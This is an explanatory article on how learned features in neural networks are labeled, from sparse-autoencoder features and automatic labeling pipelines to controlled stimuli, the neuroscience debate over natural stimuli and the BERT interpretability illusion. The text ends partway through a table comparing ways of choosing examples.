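# Labeling learned features from top-activating examples or from controlled stimuli

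## How a learned feature gets a label

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work consists of finding and naming parts of a network that respond to a recognizable property of the input, such as Hebrew text or a picture of a bridge. Such a part is called a feature, and its label is a short description of what it responds to.

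Researchers label a learned feature in two main ways. They can run a large collection of ordinary texts or images (a corpus) through the network, find the inputs that activate the feature most, and write down what these top-activating examples have in common. Or they can build controlled stimuli, inputs in which one chosen property changes while the others stay fixed, and measure the feature's response. Reading examples is much more common, largely because a language model can do it for millions of features.

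### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. A language model repeats this for every token, which is a word or word fragment. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 activations for each token, and this list can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space.

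Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons. This is possible if each property has its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and only a few properties are present at a time. If superposition is the cause, the thing to label is often a direction, and the word "feature" covers both directions and single neurons.

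To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Given a list of activations x, its first half (the encoder) computes how active each feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second half (the decoder) rebuilds the original activations from the features that are on, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant:

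x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights w and c, the directions d and the constant b to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared term penalizes poor reconstruction. The sum after it penalizes heavy use of features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. The procedure produces a numbered list of directions without labels, so someone still has to work out what each one, such as number 31,164,353, responds to.

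That list can be very long. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096. Seven months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which still leaves about 12 million to label. Researchers have since released large public dictionaries, including Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) for the Gemma 3 models.

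Nobody can label all the learned features by hand. Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team score 162 features and neurons for interpretability, and they describe even that as labor-intensive.

### The automatic labeling pipeline

The practice of having a language model write the labels goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to single neurons. GPT-4 received text marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of the pattern. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the label's score was the agreement between the predicted and real values. OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, reports results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model. A little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly.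 The summary also includes a caution that applies to all later work: even a high-scoring label describes a correlation, and it could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Bricken and colleagues applied the procedure to sparse-autoencoder features, with Claude as the labeling model. The scores were clearly better than for neurons. The usual tool is now Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call it the current standard. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

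1. Run a corpus through the model. Paulo and colleagues took 10 million tokens from a public text collection, in passages of 256 tokens.
2. Store the activations of every feature, along with the tokens on which they occurred. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on this sample, so there was nothing from which to label them.
3. Pick examples for each feature. The labeling model gets 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, and the choice of snippets makes a real difference to the label. Delphi keeps a separate set of snippets for testing.
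4. Have a language model write the label. Markers surround the activating tokens, and a list after each snippet gives their strengths.
5. Have a language model score the label, by using it to predict where the feature is active in text that played no part in writing it.

One of the worked examples in the labeling prompt illustrates the fourth step. Its snippets contain the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". In the first phrase, "over" has strength 5, "the" has 6 and "moon" has 9. The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The labeling model is instructed to keep its answer short and to ignore uninformative examples.

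Many people encounter these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where they can look up a feature's examples and label. Its main method used to follow Bills and colleagues. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a variant that also gives the labeling model the output tokens a feature promotes and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. The old method labeled one feature "citation numbers", but the next token in every top example was "8", and the new method labels the feature "say 8". Lin acknowledges that automatic labeling often gets a feature wrong.

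### Three scores for a label

Three scores are in common use, and they set the scoring model different tasks.

Bills and colleagues originally scored labels by simulation. The scoring model gets the label and a text, and estimates how active the feature is at each token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and true activations. It is 1 if the two have a perfect positive linear relation and around 0 if they have no linear relation.

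In detection, the scoring model gets the label and a handful of short texts, and answers yes or no to whether each text activates the feature, instead of estimating the activation token by token. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a label about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The answer should be yes for a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*.

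Fuzzing tests a label at the level of tokens. The scoring model is given texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. With the same football label, it should accept a text with "tight end" marked but reject a sentence about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked, even though the sentence's subject is football.

Detection and fuzzing come down to counting correct answers. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page gives the formula for fuzzing:

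score = ½ × (share of active cases the model got right + share of inactive cases it got right)

There are 100 active texts, 10 from each of 10 bands of activation strength, and 100 inactive ones. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5. In tests on Gemma 2 9B by Paulo and colleagues, randomly assigned labels had a median of 0.51 on both scores, while the pipeline's labels had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. These medians are well above chance, but too low to rely on a label without checking it further.

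Paulo and colleagues defend the yes-or-no format by arguing that a sparse feature is off nearly all the time, so predicting its activation mostly means predicting whether it is on. The three scores for a label can still differ. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. One label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it is easier to tell a marked web address from other marked text than to work out which parts of the address activate the feature.

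### Misses and false alarms

All three scores are based on the idea that a label predicts when the feature is active. If the label is "the Golden Gate Bridge", the feature should be active on inputs about the bridge and inactive on all others. The prediction can be wrong in two ways. A miss is an input that has the labeled property but does not activate the feature, and a false alarm is an input that activates the feature but lacks the property.

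EleutherAI has a compact example, a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Label it "the word *stop*" and every bus stop in the corpus is a miss. Label it "*stop* after *don't*" and each "won't stop" is a false alarm. Too broad a label produces misses, then, and too narrow a label produces false alarms. (Papers that grade the label and not the feature describe the same errors from the other side. For EleutherAI the broad label has high recall and low precision.)

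Templeton and colleagues looked for both false alarms and misses, and found false alarms much easier to measure. They took roughly 1,000 activations of a feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text fitted the label. The texts nearly always fitted when the activation was strong, and less often when it was weak. They had no comparable procedure for misses, because it is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. Instead they did a basic check, and found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was strongly active on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages.

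Top-activating examples cannot reveal misses, which are inputs that fit the label but leave the feature inactive, because the researcher selects only examples on which the feature is active. They can include false alarms, where the feature is active but the label does not fit. Adding random inactive texts is of limited help, since most features are active on under 0.1% of the data and a random inactive text rarely has anything to do with the label. EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, the documentation for Delphi, now describes an option that searches for inactive texts closely resembling the active ones.

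Even features that look clear can miss cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that anyone reading its examples would label "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active there, and its direction already contains some of the "starts with S" direction. This happens because the penalty in the training formula is smaller for one active feature than for two. If the feature for "short" also carries the information about the first letter, the general feature can stay off. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in all of the several hundred sparse autoencoders they tested.

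Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a method that does not rely on labels to estimate how common misses are. They gave a language model 15 activating snippets for a feature, had it write 10 new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Among 1,347 features whose labels had scored 0.9 or higher, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the non-activating texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave 83% of the real examples the same rating. Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and features that depend on long context, which they note may have favored simpler features. To show why misses matter, they give the example of a feature for "harmful requests"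 whose activating examples can all be harmful requests, even though the feature stays inactive on many others.

### Controlled stimuli

To look for misses directly, a researcher has to start from the property rather than the activation. With controlled stimuli, the researcher first chooses which property to vary, then makes inputs with and without it, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and then measures the feature's activation on those inputs.

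Templeton and colleagues tested candidate labels by hand for a feature that was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. The feature was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, which ruled out a label tied to Python. It was inactive on "turn rihgt" in a set of walking directions, which ruled out "typos". It was active on a division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, so "typos in code" was too narrow. They settled on "errors in code". The comparison with the walking directions is loose because all the surrounding text changes along with the property of interest. A test of another feature, for functions that add numbers, was tighter. That feature was active on the name of a function defined as x + y and inactive when the definition was x * y, a difference of one character.

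Suppose a feature in an image model has 20 top-activating examples, and all 20 are cartoon cats. The label could be "cartoon" or "cat". If most of the cartoons in the corpus come from a comic strip about a cat, the two properties are confounded, meaning they occur together and the feature may be responding to either one. More examples from the same corpus will mostly be more cartoon cats. Controlled stimuli can separate the labels with four images that show a cat and another animal, each as a drawing and as a photograph, matched in pose, size and background.

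| Image | Prediction from "cartoon" | Prediction from "cat" | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat | active | active | active | active |
| Cartoon dog | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Photograph of a cat | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| Photograph of a dog | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Under outcome A, the label "cartoon" is right on all four images, while "cat" has a miss (the photographed cat) and a false alarm (the cartoon dog). Under outcome B, the feature responds only to images with both properties, so each one-word label has a miss but no false alarm. Someone reading top-activating examples would therefore find nothing wrong with either label.

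A sweep extends the comparison from two values of a property to a whole range. The researcher might turn the photographed cat into a drawing in ten steps, flattening the shading and thickening the outlines a little each time, and plot the feature's activation at each step. A plot of activation against one property is called a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience. A sweep can also vary the shading and the outlines separately. If the activation rises as the outlines thicken but barely changes with the shading, then "thick outlines" is a better label than "cartoon", and a photograph of a cat behind iron railings might activate the feature too.

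## What top examples and controlled stimuli can each show

A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens in a corpus of 10 million is active 10,000 times. A researcher who reads its 20 top-activating examples sees the strongest 0.2% of those activations. Whether that is enough to label the feature depends on which properties occur together in the corpus.

### What twenty examples leave open

Suppose the feature responds to apologies, and 95% of the apologies in the corpus contain the word "sorry". The word itself makes no difference to the feature. Call the apology property A and the word property B. If the 20 examples were a random draw from the feature's activations, the chance that every one of them contained both properties would be

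0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

In more than a third of draws, the researcher reads 20 apologies that all contain "sorry" and cannot tell which property matters. In another 38% of draws, exactly one example lacks the word, and it is easy to dismiss as noise.

Another way to weigh the examples is to compare their probability under each candidate label. If the label were "apologies that contain the word *sorry*", all 20 examples would be certain to have both properties. Under "apologies", if 95% of apologies contain the word, the probability that all 20 have both is 0.36. The examples therefore favor the first label, which is wrong, by a factor of about 2.8. Under "the word *sorry*", the probability depends on what share of the word's uses are in apologies. If that share is also 95%, the probability is again 0.36, and the examples give no reason to prefer "apologies" to "the word *sorry*".

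Reading more examples makes an exception more likely to appear, but only slowly. If 95% of apologies contain "sorry", there is still a 13% chance that all of 40 random examples contain it, and 40 is the number of snippets Paulo and colleagues give their labeling model. The researcher needs 59 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one apology without the word. If 99% of apologies contain it, the researcher needs 299, and if all of them do, no number of corpus examples will include an exception.

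Top-activating examples can be much more misleading than a random sample. Suppose a feature is active on every apology, but the word "sorry" strengthens its response a little. Apologies without the word account for 500 of its 10,000 activations. If activation strengths follow a bell curve and "sorry" adds one standard deviation, those 500 hardly ever reach the top 20. The chance that all 20 examples contain the word rises from 36% for a random sample to about 97%. The label "apologies that contain the word *sorry*" then looks very secure, although it excludes those 500 apologies.

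### Crossing two properties

The remedy is to use controlled stimuli that include every combination of the properties, which statisticians call a factorial design. With two yes-or-no properties, the design has four cells, like the cat and dog pictures in the previous section. The table gives one sentence for each cell and the activations to expect from four features.

| Sentence | Responds to apologies | Responds to "sorry" | Needs both | Adds the two |
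|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sorry I broke the fence." | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "I apologize for breaking the fence." | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "The fence was in a sorry state." | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| "The fence was in a poor state." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four features have the same activation in the first row, which is the kind of input that fills a list of top-activating examples. The second and third rows distinguish the four features.

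Two quantities summarize the results. Write r with a subscript for the average activation in each cell, so that r₀ is the cell with neither property. The effect of A is the change it makes, averaged over inputs with and without B:

effect of A = ½ [(r_A − r₀) + (r_AB − r_B)]

The interaction measures how far the effect of one property depends on the presence of the other:

interaction = r_AB − r_A − r_B + r₀

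The interaction is 0 for the first two features and for the one that adds the properties (8 − 5 − 3 + 0), and it is 8 for the feature that requires both. A real test needs many sentences per cell, because any two sentences differ in more ways than the researcher intended. For instance, "I apologize" is more formal than "I am sorry", so with only one sentence per cell, formality would be a new confound.

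### Where controlled stimuli fall short

The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no property, so ten properties need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and 20 need more than a million. A sweep with ten steps per property reaches a million with six properties. A network can easily process a million inputs, but somebody has to construct them and keep everything else fixed. Changing one property at a time needs only k + 1 inputs for k properties, but it can miss interactions completely. For example, suppose a feature responds only when a text contains both an apology and the word "sorry". If a researcher starts from "The fence was in a poor state" and adds either property alone, the feature doesn't respond, and the researcher concludes that neither property matters.

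Controlled stimuli also test only the properties that somebody thought of. If the feature is active on apologies only in replies to customer complaints, its activation is zero on all four sentences about the fence. The researcher learns that the label is wrong but not how to improve it. A list of top-activating examples would suggest a better label, because every example would be a reply to a complaint.

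Constructed inputs may also be unlike anything the network normally processes. Its response to a drawing on a blank background or a sentence without context might be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary photographs or documents. Neuroscientists have debated this problem for decades and have measured how serious it can be.

### The dispute over natural stimuli in neuroscience

To find out what a neuron in the visual system responds to, a neuroscientist shows an animal images and records how fast the neuron fires. The traditional images are bars, spots and gratings (striped patterns), because the experimenter can control their angle, width and contrast exactly. By 2005 a growing number of laboratories were using photographs and films of natural scenes instead. That December, *Nature Neuroscience* printed two opposing articles back to back. *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen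 and Dan, 2005) argued for natural stimuli, and *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argued against relying on them. A month earlier, Dan and Rust had both contributed to a review, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), which contains the fullest statement of the case for natural stimuli.

Rust and Movshon's main objection to using natural images is confounding. The usual way to analyze responses to natural images was reverse correlation, in which the experimenter shows a long series of images, collects those that made the neuron fire, and works out what they have in common. Researchers do something similar with a feature's top-activating examples. The method can give an unbiased answer with random noise, because no part of a noise image predicts any other part. But many properties of photographs are correlated, so a pattern may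 appear in the collected images because the neuron responds to it or because it tends to accompany another pattern that the neuron responds to. Rust and Movshon accept that the experimenter can correct for these correlations if the neuron's computation is simple. If its form is unknown, the correction requires an assumption about the computation that the experiment is supposed to reveal.

The old standard model of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, was a filter followed by a threshold. The closer an image was to the filter's pattern, the more the neuron fired. By 2005 researchers had added five groups of corrections for effects such as adaptation to contrast and suppression by stimuli outside the neuron's own patch of the visual field. According to Rust and Movshon, researchers had found all of these effects with synthetic rather than natural stimuli.

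They do see two uses for natural stimuli. The first is testing models built from responses to artificial stimuli. If such a model cannot predict responses to natural scenes, it is incomplete. The failed prediction does not identify the missing mechanism, so the experimenter has to go back to stimuli designed to isolate one mechanism at a time. The second use is exploration. They allow that natural stimuli may be the best or only way to begin studying neurons in higher visual areas, which have complex properties and unknown circuitry.

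Felsen and Dan note that most ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimuli whose properties the experimenter sets. They doubt that this approach alone can explain how an animal copes with real scenes, and they call natural stimuli "vital". Bruno Olshausen gives the underlying argument in his section of the joint review. In a linear system, the response to a combination of stimuli is the sum of the responses to its parts, so responses to a small set of simple stimuli are enough to predict all the others. Visual neurons are not linear, so their responses to bars and gratings may not predict their responses to combinations of these or to natural scenes. Experimenters can't test every combination, so they have to guess where the important interactions will appear, and Olshausen's guess is that they appear in the scenes an animal actually encounters. He adds that simple stimuli are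 often designed around what experimenters already expect neurons to do. His arguments for natural images therefore rest on the first two limits from the previous section, the number of combinations and the properties nobody thought of.

Experimental support also came from *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005), which recorded from V1 neurons in anesthetized cats. The researchers identified the pattern or patterns each neuron preferred, then built a random image to match each natural one, with the same overall contrast and the same amount of a preferred pattern. The standard model of complex cells, a common type of V1 neuron, predicts that the two images will have the same effect. But in the 14 complex cells tested, the response rose more steeply with the strength of the pattern when the rest of the image was natural. The 14 simple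 cells tested, the other main type, showed no significant difference. The effect in complex cells depended on how the components of a natural image line up to form structures such as edges. Using only random images would therefore have underestimated these neurons' sensitivity to their own preferred patterns.

This is good evidence that context matters. Felsen and colleagues could attribute the difference to context only because they held the contrast and the preferred pattern fixed, so their experiment supports including natural images among the stimuli more than it supports giving up control.

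The two sides also interpreted the same results differently. The joint review reports that current models predicted about 40% of the explainable variation in V1 responses to natural scenes, which is the variation left after accounting for the neurons' own noise. In V4, a higher area that processes color, texture and shape, the preliminary figure was about 10%. Olshausen took the V1 results as a sign that something fundamental was missing, while Rust and Movshon thought they showed only that the fitted models left out mechanisms that were already well known. Carandini and colleagues could not settle the matter because nobody had yet built a model with many of the known mechanisms and tested it on complex films.

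Both sides agreed that an adequate model must predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural ones, but they disagreed about whether natural stimuli should also help to build the model. Their positions are closer for higher visual areas. According to the joint review, gratings may be hopeless for characterizing neurons beyond V1 until researchers have explored those neurons widely with natural images. Rust and Movshon make a similar exception.

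Researchers have continued to argue over natural and synthetic stimuli. A 2019 review by Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues, *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision*, still lists both difficulties: properties within a scene are often strongly correlated, and many models fail on stimuli unlike those used to fit them. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, Movshon restated the case for synthetic stimuli, and Johannes Burge objected that the field was full of models that fit artificial stimuli very well but generalize poorly to natural ones. David Brainard proposed a compromise, using physically accurate computer graphics to change an object's color or the light falling on it while keeping the scene realistic. More recently, Ulanovsky called on the field in *Natural Neuroscience* to move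 away from overcontrolled experiments altogether.

Researchers rarely have a model of what a newly found feature in the middle of a large network computes, so the feature is more like a neuron in a higher visual area than one in V1. Both sides' reasoning therefore favors starting with natural inputs, and top-activating examples are an easy way to do so. Under Rust and Movshon's scheme, however, the resulting label is only a hypothesis, which researchers then test with controlled stimuli, as they did with curve detectors in image models.

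### Hue tuning that changes with the scene

Controlled stimuli can also mislead. Many neurons in V4, for example, fire more for some hues than others. Benjamin and colleagues, in *Hue tuning curves in V4 change with visual context*, asked whether a tuning curve measured with plain colors describes what such a neuron does in a natural scene. A tuning curve is useful beyond the stimuli in the experiment only if the property has a similar effect on the neuron's response to many other stimuli, and experimenters seldom check this.

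In the experiment, two macaques viewed single uniform hues from all around the color wheel in one set of sessions and 551 natural images in another. With the uniform hues, 79 of 90 neurons in the first monkey gave reliable hue tuning curves, but only 17 of 80 did in the second, so most of the evidence comes from one animal.

The researchers then used each neuron's plain-screen curve to predict its firing in natural scenes from the hues in its part of the image. For all but one neuron, the prediction was worse than guessing the neuron's average firing rate. A neuron that preferred orange screens did not, on average, fire more when a scene contained orange.

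That result alone could have been due to a confound. Green in photographs mostly comes from plants, which have a distinctive texture, so a response to the texture could hide an unchanged response to green. To check, Benjamin and colleagues estimated hue tuning from the natural-scene responses, using two models. One predicted firing from the mixture of hues in the image. The preferred hues it estimated had almost no correlation (−0.02) with those from the plain screens.

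The other model used an image-classification network to predict each neuron's response, so it could also account for texture and shape. The researchers removed color from all pixels of one hue, in steps from 5% to 100%, and recorded how the predicted response changed. Again the tuning did not match the plain-screen curves, this time in both monkeys. Curves from two halves of the natural-scene data agreed with each other much better than with the plain-screen curves, so noise does not explain the mismatch. The monkeys never saw the edited images, so the natural-scene tuning is an estimate from models of the neurons. However, the method did recover the right curves from simulated neurons with known tuning.

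This is probably because these neurons respond to combinations of hue and other properties. In factorial terms, there is a large interaction between hue and context, and a plain screen tests only one context. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, treat a tuning curve as one slice through a landscape with many dimensions, where height is the neuron's response. A slice taken elsewhere can have a different shape. They found an image that activates a neuron very strongly, then measured how the response falls off as the image changes around that peak.

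In the hue study, the researchers first tried to measure hue tuning in their network-based model by showing it plain fields of color. This failed even for simulated neurons whose true tuning they knew. They suspect that plain fields were too different from the photographs used to train the network. Editing the color in real photographs worked. The equivalent for a learned feature in an artificial network is to take ordinary texts or images from the corpus, change one property in each, and repeat the change across many different contexts. The label can be general if the effect is similar in all of them, but it has to include the context if the effect varies.

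### Images that suppress a neuron

Labels usually describe what makes a neuron or feature most active. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found that this is only half the description for V4 neurons. Many of these neurons fire at a moderate baseline rate, which some images raise and others lower. The researchers call the images that raise it most preferred and those that lower it most anti-preferred. The anti-preferred images had features as vivid as those of the preferred images, and they reduced firing below its level for a gray screen.

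Gondur and colleagues trained a network to imitate each recorded neuron and ran 500,000 natural images through these model neurons. For each neuron, they kept the ten images with the highest predicted response (preferred) and the ten with the lowest (anti-preferred), and showed them to the monkey in a later session. The typical preferred image produced more firing than 98.5% of randomly chosen images, while the typical anti-preferred image produced more firing than only 5.5% of them.

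They then tested how much each kind of image reveals about a neuron by training a new network on a model neuron's responses to a limited set of images and having it predict the responses to random ones. Below about 5,000 training images, a set with both preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than a random set. Either kind alone did worse than random images. Even well-chosen extremes are a biased sample, and with larger sets the random images eventually worked better.

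People showed the same pattern when they studied reference images and then picked which of two new images would produce the larger response. For model V4 neurons, they did best when the references included both extremes, and they did about as well with only preferred images as with no references.

How far this carries over to learned features depends on whether the feature can take negative values. A sparse-autoencoder feature is never negative, so no input can push it below a baseline. A feature read as a plain direction, with no ReLU, can have large negative values, so its label needs to cover both ends of its range. Gondur and colleagues ran the same tests on units of ResNet50, an image-classification network. After a ReLU, the units mostly had a single long tail of strong responses. For these units, people did equally well with preferred images alone and with both kinds, and a network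 trained on preferred images alone did better than one trained on random images.

Even so, adding anti-preferred images improved the network's predictions substantially. Gondur and colleagues explain this using the example of a unit that detects dogs. A model trained only on pictures of dogs may fit the small differences in the unit's response between breeds, sizes and coats, and never learn that the unit is inactive for cats, airplanes and fruit. A language model that labels the unit from its top-activating examples is also given only dogs, and could just as easily name a breed as dogs in general.

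## Reading the same feature from different examples

A researcher who worries that a confound is hidden in a corpus can read examples from a second corpus, or read examples that activate the feature weakly along with those that activate it most strongly. Both checks take little work because they don't require constructing inputs. In experiments, both have led to quite different labels for the same feature.

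### Neuron 221 in BERT

The classic case predates the common use of sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT places a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often represent the whole sentence by the 768 final-layer activations at that token, so each final-layer neuron has one activation per sentence.

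Neuron 221 in the same model had different top-activating sentences in each of three corpora. In a corpus of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" and Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill", so "song titles" looked like a good label. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In sentences from online novels, they described a character taking out an object, such as a walkie-talkie from a coat.

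To find out how common this was, the researchers used four corpora containing 624,712 sentences: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 random pieces of Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from novels. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of them shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

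| Source of the ten sentences | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

Annotators found patterns in the top-activating sentences too often to have imagined them all. But the patterns often changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The samples are small, with five to eight neuron sets from each corpus.

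The top sentences for random directions had clear patterns as often as those for neurons, even though there was no reason to think the random directions represented anything. A clear pattern in ten top-activating examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in particular.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's 768 activations. The corpora therefore occupy different regions of the space, and the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from region to region. Activation strength isn't always enough to choose between corpora, because the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of comparisons between two corpora.

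A second cause explains why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so any small neighborhood of the space tends to contain sentences on one topic. If the ten sentences at the edge of a region are neighbors, they will have something in common whichever direction the researcher was following. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both values are very low on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result only modestly supports the claim that the patterns come mainly from local similarity.

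A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. Removing that 1%, or even the most unusual 10%, did not make the illusion disappear.

The third cause is annotator error. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some patterns probably depended on the annotator.

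The researchers also distinguish three ways BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, sentences about mathematics become more frequent along one direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has such a direction, but only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is only a cluster. The neighbors of "e=mc²" may all be about mathematics, but no direction leads steadily toward more of it.

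To look for directions, they divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each fifth. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. The chance that five random counts will steadily rise or steadily fall is

2 / 5! ≈ 1.7%

In any single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs had such a trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is still far above chance, which would be about 1 in 13 million if the corpora were independent. BERT seems to have some global directions, but most trends found in one corpus are missing from at least one other.

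Top-activating examples are a poor way to find the global directions. A sentence usually involves several concepts, and the top ten sentences may share one that has nothing to do with the direction. If the direction combines ten concepts, the top ten might include one sentence for each and seem to have no pattern. The count by fifths avoids these problems because it uses the neuron's whole range of activation.

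### Sparse-autoencoder features on several corpora

The illusion is likely to be weaker with sparse-autoencoder features. A BERT neuron has an activation for every sentence, so any corpus will provide ten top-activating sentences, even if the corpus contains nothing the neuron specifically responds to. A sparse-autoencoder feature is usually off, so a corpus that lacks the relevant property may provide no examples, which is better than misleading ones. The activation also belongs to a particular token, so the labeling model can identify which word matters. The BERT study used ordinary neurons and random directions, not directions trained to be sparse.

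Paulo and colleagues compared two corpora for the same dictionary. When they replaced their usual corpus with the Pile, a text collection closer to the training data, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 1%. The features that activated were about equally easy to label, with a median detection score of 0.76 on the Pile and 0.74 on the usual corpus. A feature may still have received different labels from the two corpora.

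van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, came closer to repeating the BERT experiment. They labeled and scored the same features separately on the Pile, on C4 (another collection of web text), on Wikipedia and on computer code from GitHub. Of 258 features of the small model Pythia-160M that activated somewhere, 190 did so in all four corpora. For the larger Apertus-8B it was 189 of 264. More than a quarter of the features therefore had no examples in at least one corpus, although the samples were small, at 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens each.

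The researchers then asked whether a feature whose label scored well on one corpus also scored well on the others. Their measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the corpus changes, and values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection, reliability across corpora was 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus. Reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. This suggests that the low values are not only due to features that specialize, for instance in code.

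Detection scores can be unstable even within one corpus. Van der Ben and colleagues gave the labeling model different random sets of ten from a feature's 100 strongest examples in the Pile, and the reliability of the detection scores was only 0.18 and 0.07. When they reworded the labels and scored them on the same texts, it was 0.82 and 0.93. The choice of texts therefore mattered far more than the wording of the label. Some of this instability probably comes from the scoring, since each detection score is based on only about ten active and ten inactive texts. The labels stayed similar by automatic measures of text similarity, but these measures also failed to reflect large changes in score. It is therefore unclear how often a sparse-autoencoder feature changes its apparent meaning as completely as neuron 221 did.

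### Examples from the whole range of activation

The other option is to keep the corpus and choose different examples from it. For more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the 40 snippets they gave the labeling model. They used either the top-activating examples, a random sample of all activating examples, or examples from each decile (tenth) of the activation range. The scoring texts always included ten from each decile.

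| Examples given to the labeling model | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score | Typical weakness of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | too narrow |
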